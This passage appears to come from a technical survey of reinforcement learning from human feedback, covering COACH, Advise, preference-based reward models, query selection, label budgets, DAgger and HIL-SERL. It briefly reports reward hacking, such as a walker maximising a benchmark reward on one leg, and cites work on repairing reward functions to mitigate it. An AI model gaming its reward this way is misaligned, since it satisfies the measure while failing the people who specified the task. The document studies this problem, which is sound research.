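A trainer who is unfamiliar with advantages may give another kind of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed three kinds. With reward feedback, the trainer gives the immediate reward R(s, a). With policy feedback, the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 if the action matches it and 0 otherwise. With advantage feedback, the trainer gives the advantage under the agent's current policy.

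Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t of an episode by γᵗ and uses a trace that does not fade. The proof for reward feedback regroups the updates by action. Each signal reinforces all the actions before it, so each action receives the sum of all the signals from that moment on. With the discounting, this sum estimates Q(s, a), and the total update is the same as in REINFORCE, a long-established policy-gradient algorithm. For advantage feedback, the later signals average to zero, leaving only the action's own advantage, which gives the same gradient.

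E-COACH therefore has the same guarantee as other policy-gradient methods. Shah and colleagues use results from Agarwal and colleagues to conclude that it converges to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead uphill. They assume a consistent trainer, whose feedback always follows the stated formula. The derivation also treats the policy as fixed during an episode, but the algorithm updates it after every step, so it matches REINFORCE only approximately unless the updates are small.

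Original COACH can settle on a worse policy because it has no discount factor γ. Shah and colleagues give an example with five states where the agent starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but without discounting left is worth 14, so COACH learns to go left. Lowering λ would also shrink the later reward, but they point out that λ cannot replace γ in general, because it does not reduce the weight of states that the agent reaches late in an episode.

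Some of the three kinds of feedback are more realistic than others. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely give one-step rewards, citing Ho and colleagues' 2019 work on feedback as communication. Policy feedback is closest to what the trainers in that work gave, but the proof for it has a gap.

### Policy feedback in a task that ends at the goal

To prove convergence under policy feedback, Shah and colleagues argue that always matching the target policy earns an agent the infinite sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mismatch removes a term, so the target policy must have the highest return. In a task that ends at the goal, however, the sum stops when the agent reaches it.

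Suppose a delivery robot is one step from the door. Each step forward earns 1, each step back earns 0, and going in ends the episode. Going straight in is worth 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, taking one step back and then two forward is worth γ + γ² = 1.71, and stepping back and forth for ever is worth γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74. Both are worth more than going straight in whenever γ is above about 0.62. The target policy is then not even a local optimum, because making the step back slightly more likely raises the return.

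Giving −1 instead of 0 for wrong actions solves the problem in this example, since the detour is then worth only 0.71. The penalty does not help if one wrong action leads to many right ones. On a one-way street, the robot might drive past the door and need six correct moves to go round the block and come in. At γ = 0.9, the extra lap is worth 3.22, compared with 1 for stopping at the door the first time.

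The proof does hold in a continuing task, because the sum never ends. It also holds if the signal on arrival equals what the endless sum would have been, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9.

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, E-COACH did well with policy feedback in a 10-by-10 grid world. The runs lasted only 150 episodes, and once a policy rarely steps back, the updates that would make it step back more often are very small. The agents may therefore have stayed near the target policy even if it was not optimal for the feedback. TAMER also learned well from policy feedback, where its discount factor of 0 protects it from this problem, but it did badly with reward feedback and struggled with advantage feedback.

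### Reading feedback as evidence about the right action

If people use feedback to communicate which actions are correct, a program can use it to estimate which action is correct instead of adding it up. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), did this with an algorithm called Advise. It has one parameter, C, the probability that a "right" or "wrong" label is accurate. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal is:

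C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, this probability is 80% for a surplus of one label, 94% for two and 98% for three. If only one action in each state can be optimal, labels for the other actions also count as evidence. The agent also learns from an ordinary reward, and it decides what to do by multiplying the probabilities from the labels by those from the reward.

An extra "right" label can never make an action look worse, so Advise would not fail as TAMER did with the ball and cylinder. Griffith and colleagues argue that the agent will eventually receive enough information to choose the optimal policy, provided C is not exactly 0.5. Inaccurate labels can make this slow. At C = 0.55, a correct action needs about 100 labels to collect ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and even then the estimated probability that it is optimal is only 88%.

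The argument also assumes that errors are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) note in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges a situation once is more likely to misjudge it again, so more labels from that person would strengthen the mistake. Policy-dependent feedback causes a similar problem. If a trainer praises a mediocre action ten times while the agent is performing badly, Advise needs more than ten disapprovals to treat the action as wrong.

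Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best method that converted labels into rewards. When the trainer responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored higher on Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). Setting C, the assumed probability that a label is correct, to 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 removed most of the benefit.

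Cederborg and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers. On the harder of two boards, the agent's average score over 1,000 games was 354 without a teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with people. The simulated teacher marked any departure from one winning strategy as wrong, while people accepted several strategies. The volunteers judged recordings of games that the researchers had played, so no learner's progress could change their standards. The experiment shows that people can supply useful labels, but it does not test whether Advise works when feedback depends on the learner's current policy.

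The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and the instructions they received affected how useful their labels were. Pac-Man's average score was 371 when Cederborg and colleagues told the volunteers that silence would count as a sign that it had made no mistake, compared with 410 when they said silence would count as a sign that it could have done better.

Silence can be informative, although TAMER and COACH ignore it. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) shows that trainers use feedback in many ways. Some praise correct actions and ignore mistakes. If a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and says nothing otherwise, silence lowers the probability that an action was right from 50% to about 17%. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), makes this kind of inference, and a second version also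 estimates which strategy the trainer is using. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, 2014) reports that both versions learned a simple one-step task from people faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. Results were similar with simulated trainers on tasks with many steps. Like Advise, SABL assumes that a trainer's judgement of an action does not depend on how the agent has been behaving.

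### Neural-network versions

The original COACH used hand-built image features and a linear policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced these with a neural network and trained agents in Minecraft from raw images. They first trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the game, so that it would not have to learn visual features from the trainer's feedback. The program also stored short stretches of experience that ended in feedback and reused them for later updates.

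When Arumugam and colleagues tested linear COACH, the agent sometimes became locked into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. This happens because, with a softmax policy, each update changes an action's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability. If the agent takes an action 99.9% of the time, disapproval has only a thousandth of its full effect. They added a term that keeps the probabilities closer to equal, so a few feedback signals can change the agent's preferred action.

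Deep COACH learned to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals per task. Most of the early feedback on the block task was disapproval, and the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. On the patrol task it stopped frequently, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The two trainers were co-authors, and they ran only five trials of the block task and three of the patrol task.

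Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because trainers find random behaviour hard to judge. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the policy-gradient theory requires the agent to sample its actions. The convergence guarantee therefore does not apply. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz report that a neural-network version of Policy Shaping matched or outperformed their baselines on average in simulation.

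A more recent method keeps the reward model and tries to remove the effect of changing standards from the data. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used scores that 50 people gave in the GUIDE study while agents learned three visual games. In GUIDE, the scores supplemented a sparse task reward, and a regression model predicted them after the person left. Ji and Chen found that one evaluator gave very different scores to nearly identical clips at different times. They attribute this to rising expectations, although lapses in attention could produce the same pattern.

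Pref-GUIDE compares only scores that the person gave within the same five-second window. Each window contains ten clips, which make 45 pairs, and scores that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. Pref-GUIDE then fits a reward model to the pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. If the person's standard rises over several minutes, it is still almost the same for both clips in a pair, so the rise has little effect on which clip scores higher.

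With the 15 evaluators who had scored best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way outperformed GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game, in which the agent searches for treasure. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the averaged votes. This gave the best results of the human-feedback methods in every game. It also outperformed the detailed rewards that experts had written for two of the games.

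## Learning a reward function from comparisons of behaviour

Pref-GUIDE converts a person's scores into comparisons. Most current methods instead ask people for comparisons from the start and fit a reward model to the answers. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's practice.

### The procedure

1. The agent runs its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
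2. The program cuts the trajectories into segments, often one or two seconds long.
3. The program picks pairs of segments and shows them to a person.
4. The person picks the better segment, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
5. The program adds the new labels to the old ones and updates the reward model.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the model's predictions as the reward.
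7. The process starts again with the improved policy.

The reward model is usually a neural network. Adding up its predictions over a segment gives the segment's predicted return, R. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P that a person prefers the first segment is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

For the delivery robot, whose routes A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0, a person who sees the whole of each route should give these answers:

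| Comparison | Difference in return | Probability of preferring the first route |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 2 | 0.88 |
| B with C | 1 | 0.73 |
| A with C | 3 | 0.95 |

The program fits the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels:

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first segment, 0 if they preferred the second and 0.5 for a tie. The program discards "can't tell" answers.

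Suppose the model already has the correct returns for routes A and B. A label that favours A gives a loss of 0.13, and one that favours B gives a loss of 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is P − y, so a label for A widens the predicted difference in proportion to 0.12, and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.88. Since 88% of labels favour A and 12% favour B, the two effects cancel on average, leaving the estimate unchanged.

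Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the predicted probability of preferring A to C from 0.95 to 0.91.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Returns of 103, 101 and 100 would produce the same answers as 3, 1 and 0, because only the differences enter the formula. An added constant is harmless if every episode has the same length. If the agent can end an episode early, however, adding a constant to the reward for each step can change which policy is best, as excess approval did in the TAMER experiments.

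Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings. When a simulated robot fell over, they let the episode continue instead of ending it as usual, and applied a penalty that the reward model had to learn. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes another solution, for a simulated delivery task. In 72 of 500 pairs, one segment reached an end state in fewer than three steps while the other lasted all three. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the difference between the two returns in these pairs, so people's answers provide evidence about the constant's value.

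The scale of the rewards can also be unclear. Someone who always picks the better route gives the same answers for returns of 30, 10 and 0 as for 3, 1 and 0. Their choices show how close the returns are only if they sometimes pick the worse route. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the learned reward as one of a class of functions that predict the same preferences, and do not claim to recover the true one.

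A third ambiguity affects training more directly. A label depends on a segment's total reward, but most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward for each step. If a five-step segment has a total reward of 3, each step could be worth 0.6, or one step could be worth 3 and the others 0. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch severely limits policy learning. The same situations appear in many segments, so more labels can narrow the possibilities, but with few labels, how the reward is divided among steps depends largely on the neural network.

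PAWS learns an advantage for each whole segment, then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each segment in proportion to exp(advantage/λ). With λ = 1, a segment with an advantage of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. PAWS outperformed existing methods on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks with labels from a scripted teacher. But every action in a segment receives the same weight, so the policy also imitates mistakes in otherwise good segments.

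### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For most tasks, the labels came from contractors who did not know the algorithm and had only a short description of the goal. They took three to five seconds per comparison.

With 700 human labels per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success, so the agent received useful rewards earlier. On a four-legged robot, human labels worked significantly better than scripted ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

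The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, agents improved substantially on most games and often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because the clips were too short to judge. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed one that used the same type of algorithm but was trained on the game's score. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

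The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. The backflipping robot learned to land upright and flip again. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes of scenery confused it. The researchers labelled these comparisons themselves. The evidence of success comes from the videos, since there was no true reward to measure against.

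### Reusing experience and exploring before asking

The 2017 method used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from new experience and then discard it. These algorithms cope well with a changing reward model but need a lot of experience. Off-policy algorithms instead store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, but the stored rewards become outdated as the reward model changes.

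*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changed. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes the computation this requires as the method's main limitation.

PEBBLE also has the agent explore without feedback for its first 10,000 steps, before any clips are labelled. An untrained agent moves at random, so its first clips would otherwise show similar, aimless movements that are hard to compare. At each exploration step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states in the buffer, so it earns the most by reaching unfamiliar states.

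With 1,400 scripted labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward benchmark with as many as 2,100 labels. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling the buffer improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further.

Lee and colleagues also acted as trainers themselves, using 50 comparisons to teach a hopping robot to backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's reward earned the maximum score using only one leg, whereas 200 human comparisons taught it to walk on both. They were experts in the method, so a novice might need more comparisons.

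### Learning without a reward model

A reward model adds another network to train and another source of error, so some methods use preferences to change the policy directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers use to fine-tune language models. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that DPO and similar methods need comparisons between full trajectories from the same starting state, and environments in which an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. Text generation meets the second requirement, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. But when a robot pushes a cup, chance affects where the cup ends up, and one clip may look better because the robot started closer to the cup.

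SP3O works with segments that start in different states. Several evaluators compare each pair, and SP3O converts the share who prefer the first segment into a difference in return by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. If 88% prefer the first, the difference is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. SP3O then makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely, in proportion to that difference. It reuses the labels for several updates by correcting for how much the policy has changed since it produced the segments.

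The inversion needs enough evaluators to produce some disagreement. If everyone prefers the same segment, the formula gives an infinite difference. If each of five evaluators has a 0.88 probability of preferring the better segment, all five will prefer it about half the time. A practical version therefore has to limit the estimate.

SP3O outperformed three other methods in most tests on simulated robots and language-model fine-tuning, and its lead grew as the tasks became longer. None of the four methods used a reward model, so the comparison does not show that omitting one is better. Taranovic and colleagues argue that methods without a reward model struggle when there are few preferences. A program with a reward model can also assign rewards to any amount of practice that nobody has judged.

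### Segment length

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per label but less so per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed rose in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames would have required many more labels to reach the same performance.

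Single steps were also too short in later experiments. PEBBLE uses 50 steps for locomotion and ten for manipulation. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with different goals, compared segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps with 300 queries per teacher. Longer segments improved performance, and segment length mattered more than whether the program selected uncertain pairs.

Segments can also be too long, because comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to work out which steps the person liked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories anyway, because people judging short segments also consider where the agent is heading, which a simple sum of rewards leaves out. For example, a robot walking towards its goal looks better than one walking away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same.

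Assmus and colleagues include this forecast in their model of the evaluator. Discounting shrinks any error in the forecast as the segment gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, 91% of the error remains after a ten-step segment and 61% after a 50-step one. But SP3O's correction for policy changes multiplies one ratio per step, and that product becomes less stable over long segments. In a small test, both very short and very long segments could reduce performance.

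Each label can also be used to produce more training data. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cut 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each labelled pair of clips and gave them all the original label. This usually helped, but not on every task. Some snippets can get the wrong label because the clip that is better overall may contain a worse moment.

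### Batch size

Programs usually collect labels in sessions, and the agent trains between them. With a budget of 1,400 labels, PEBBLE collects 140 per session on two of the locomotion tasks and 70 on the third, with 20,000 training steps between sessions. At three to five seconds per label, a session of 140 takes about 7 to 12 minutes.

For a given label budget, larger batches let the person label in fewer sessions, but more of the labels then describe behaviour that the agent soon abandons as its policy changes.

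Large batches can also contain many similar questions, because the pairs that look most informative individually may all concern the same uncertainty. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing informative measurements, to select comparisons from each batch, which several people can then answer at the same time.

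### Which pairs to ask about

The usual way to choose which pairs to ask about is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and pick pairs on which their predictions disagree. Christiano and colleagues used three models, considered ten times as many pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the predictions varied most. A pair with predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would rank far above one for which all three models predicted 0.5. PEBBLE's default rule instead favours pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5, which may be close calls that people find hard to judge.

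Choosing uncertain pairs has not reliably improved performance. It made performance worse on some of the 2017 tasks. Lee and colleagues found that it helped on four-legged walking and the harder manipulation tasks, but made little difference on simpler ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that, on two of 12 tasks, one algorithm did much worse when it chose its questions than when it asked at random.

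Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is trying to pick up blocks. Asking whether the robot should avoid hurting people may improve the reward model overall, but the answer does not help the robot grasp a block. In a simple navigation task, they found that random and disagreement-based selection both tended to pick behaviour that the current policy no longer produced.

Hu and colleagues' solution, QPA, picks pairs at random from recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the policy's training data from those trajectories while labels are still coming in. With the same number of scripted labels, QPA outperformed PEBBLE on all six locomotion tasks, even though it used one reward model instead of three. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the pairs came from the whole replay buffer.

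If people compare only recent behaviour, they cannot express a preference for a better approach that the agent never tries. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) show a QPA agent in a navigation task that was still stuck in a poor region after 20 labels. They trained three agents together on one reward model. The first maximises the learned reward, while the other two also earn a bonus for being easy to tell apart, as long as their predicted return stays within 10% of the first agent's.

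PB² got past the poor region in the navigation task and did much better than QPA with four labels, but QPA was slightly ahead with ten. In a maze, PB² was the worst of the five methods with eight labels and the best with 20. These averages come from only five runs each and vary widely. PB² had a clearer advantage on simulated walking when the scripted teacher labelled near-ties at random, with a return of about 750 compared with about 400 for QPA. Differences between the agents make their clips easier to tell apart.

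Driss and colleagues also gave each agent a separate reward model from an ensemble, without the bonus. The models soon became so similar that the agents performed much like QPA. This may be another reason ensemble disagreement is a poor guide to what the program still needs to learn.

For a single agent, asking people to compare randomly chosen examples of its recent behaviour is a sensible default. When people can make very few comparisons, it is worth using extra computing time to generate more varied behaviour first. UBP2 does this by planning towards behaviour with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, and it chooses comparisons in a similar way. On simulated manipulation tasks, it learned faster on average than earlier methods, although the planner may account for much of the gain.

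A question is only useful if the person can answer it. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), people could skip difficult pairs, and the program asked more random questions to reduce the number of difficult ones. *SPEAR* (2026) replaces the person with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. SPEAR predicts how likely the model is to answer and favours pairs that are both informative and answerable. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) direct questions at the features of a task that earlier human teaching left unclear, and tell the person which features to look at. In simulation with few queries, choosing questions this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8%.

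### When to ask again

A reward model is most accurate for behaviour like the clips people have judged. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that none of those clips contain, so labels collected only at the start become less useful. The Pong agents that kept up endless rallies had this problem.

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their labels before training and then asked for labels less and less often. The rate fell to half its initial value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. Keeping to such a schedule with people is difficult, and progress on the hopping task was irregular because one contractor did not follow it. On Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new behaviour had enough influence on it.

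Hu and colleagues found that on some complex tasks, QPA improved quickly while labels were arriving and then stalled when they stopped. With more labels, spread throughout training, it often learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward. Using the whole label budget early is therefore risky, even if the agent is learning quickly.

### How many labels

The number of labelled pairs varies widely between current experiments. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, a 2026 paper on learning from stored data, follows standard benchmarks in using 2,000 per task. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 100 for a simulated walker and 1,000 for opening a door. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten.

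| Source | Task | Labels per task | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 | People |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated locomotion | 400 to 1,400 | Scripted teacher |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated manipulation | 2,500 to 50,000 | Scripted teacher |
| Lee and colleagues | New behaviours | 50 to 200 | The researchers |
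| *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | Locomotion and navigation | 2,000 | Scripted teacher |
| Driss and colleagues | Simple navigation | 4 to 20 | Scripted teacher |
| Luu and colleagues | Locomotion and manipulation | 10, plus generated labels | Scripted teacher |

Many researchers consider the larger label budgets unrealistic. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* argues that people can't reasonably be expected to give thousands of labels but can manage about a hundred. Luu and colleagues call even the usual hundreds to thousands an unsustainable burden.

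At the speed of the 2017 contractors, 2,000 labels would take about two to three hours. A company could easily pay for that once, but someone teaching a household robot a new chore would probably not spend that long labelling, and the work starts again with every task. A budget of 50,000 labels would take 42 to 69 hours. A scripted teacher answers instantly, so benchmark results can hide how long the labelling would take a person.

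The few-shot method reduces the number of labels a new task needs by training a reward model on related tasks and then adapting it. But *PrefO2O* (2026) points out that training on the earlier tasks takes thousands of labels for each of about ten tasks, and that adapting to the new task can still take hundreds or more. *PrefO2O* aims to transfer preferences to a new task with no further human labels.

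Luu and colleagues generate the missing labels by using a model trained on many videos to match unlabelled clips with similar labelled ones, then copying the preferences across. Ten scripted labels become 10,000 labelled pairs for locomotion or 50,000 for manipulation. The generated labels add no new human judgement, so a mistake in one of the original ten can spread to thousands of pairs.

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start with a rough reward written by a designer or a language model, or inferred from demonstrations. They then learn a correction from preferences and add it to the rough reward. On a simulated button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward inferred from demonstrations reached 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and learning a correction reached 100%. The rough reward also gives the agent some guidance early in training, so people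 have more meaningful clips to compare.

Counting labels can be a misleading way to measure human effort, because some take longer to give than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measured people's time instead. Each comparison took longer than a sparse label, but 20 minutes of comparisons produced considerably better agents than 20 minutes of sparse labels. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watched two videos of a real robot and compared them on several criteria. Collecting several labels from each pair made each label about 1.85 times faster to give, because people did not have to watch new videos for every label.

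## Correcting the agent by taking over control

A person who takes over the controls shows the agent what to do, rather than leaving it to find better behaviour by itself as approval and comparisons do. This method grew out of attempts to train robots to copy people, which often failed after the robot's first small mistake.

### Why copied behaviour drifts

In behaviour cloning, a person performs the task while a program records each state and the action the person took. A network then learns to predict the action from the state, without any reward. If a careful driver demonstrates the task for a delivery robot, the recordings only show the middle of the pavement. When a small steering error takes the robot to the edge, it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

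*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) bounds how much a policy's mistakes can add to its cost. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. The policy's expected total cost is then at most T²ε more than the expert's. The bound contains T² because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 10 for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step task. In some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

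Recording more demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a video game by copying a person, and the kart kept falling off the track no matter how many of the person's laps they added to the training data. The laps were nearly identical, and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

### DAgger

Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself reaches:

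1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy to copy the expert.
2. The policy runs, and the program records the states it visits.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those states.
4. The program adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

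For a task of T steps, the extra cost is now at most uTε plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it, and ε is the error rate in the states that the policies visited during training. If a wrong turn adds at most 3 to the robot's total cost and ε is 0.001, uTε is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200, so doubling the length of the task only doubles this part of the bound.

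The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the robot can drive into a canal, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The bound is also useful only if ε is small, which requires a single policy that can match the expert in all the states that successive policies have visited. Finally, the training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues guarantee this when the loss is strongly convex, and so has a single minimum, which is generally not true for neural networks.

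Later theory supports the condition about recovery. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that querying the expert during training gives no advantage over behaviour cloning in the worst case. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes a result in which DAgger does better if no single wrong action worsens the outcome by more than a fixed amount. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) raises the possibility that DAgger's practical benefits come from something other than its handling of long tasks.

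DAgger brought large benefits in the 2011 experiments. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained only by copying the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert's answers for those states taught them to get free.

### Letting the person decide when to step in

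It is hard to give the right steering angle for a vehicle that someone else is driving. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that DAgger gives experts little feedback on the effects of their actions, which may make their answers worse. HG-DAgger, a human-gated version from 2019, instead lets the expert watch and take full control at any time. The policy then learns to copy what the expert did.

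With human gating, the person no longer has to label every state and provides labels only after stepping in. But DAgger's bound assumes labels for all the states the policy visits. If the person misses a mistake, the agent gets no correction for it.

### Adding reinforcement learning

A policy that only copies corrections cannot become better than the person who gives them. With reinforcement learning, the agent can start from the corrections and keep whatever works best. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can work well on physical robots, using a system called HIL-SERL.

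HIL-SERL keeps a demonstration store, which starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a training store, which holds the steps taken during training. Steps that a person controls go into both stores, while the agent's own steps go only into the training store. Each update draws half its data from each store, which gives human actions extra weight. If the demonstration store holds 5,000 steps and the training store 50,000, each corrective step is drawn 11 times as often as each of the agent's own steps.

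A critic network learns to predict the return from each action, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher predicted returns, whether the person or the program took them. The program therefore does not assume that the corrections are right. The reward comes from an image classifier that gives 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. To train the classifier, Luo and colleagues typically collected 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes. Later rewards are discounted, which also favours finishing quickly.

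Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. They tested each policy 100 times per task. These are five of the 12 tasks:

| Task | Training time (hours) | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
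| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test on all 12 tasks, while the policies trained by imitation averaged 49.7%. On two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, the comparison policy imitated demonstrations without takeovers. Corrections mattered most on the harder assembly tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the reinforcement learning agent inserted the memory card in 48% of tests and never assembled the dashboard.

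Luo and colleagues also tracked the intervention rate, the share of an episode's time steps in which the person is in control. On the tasks they plotted, it fell to zero for HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently for HG-DAgger.

### RECAP

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. Physical Intelligence's RECAP, the method behind π*0.6, instead trains a large vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

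The robot attempts the task many times, and an expert operator watches some attempts and takes over when necessary. People then mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step has a reward of −1, and failing adds a large penalty, so the value of a state is roughly minus the number of steps left until success. A second network learns to predict this value.

To estimate an action's advantage, the program looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement. Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 2,000 more steps to finish folding a shirt. If it predicts 1,930 more after the next 50 steps, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the forecast, so the advantage is −50 − 1,930 + 2,000 = 20. If it predicts 1,970, the advantage is −20.

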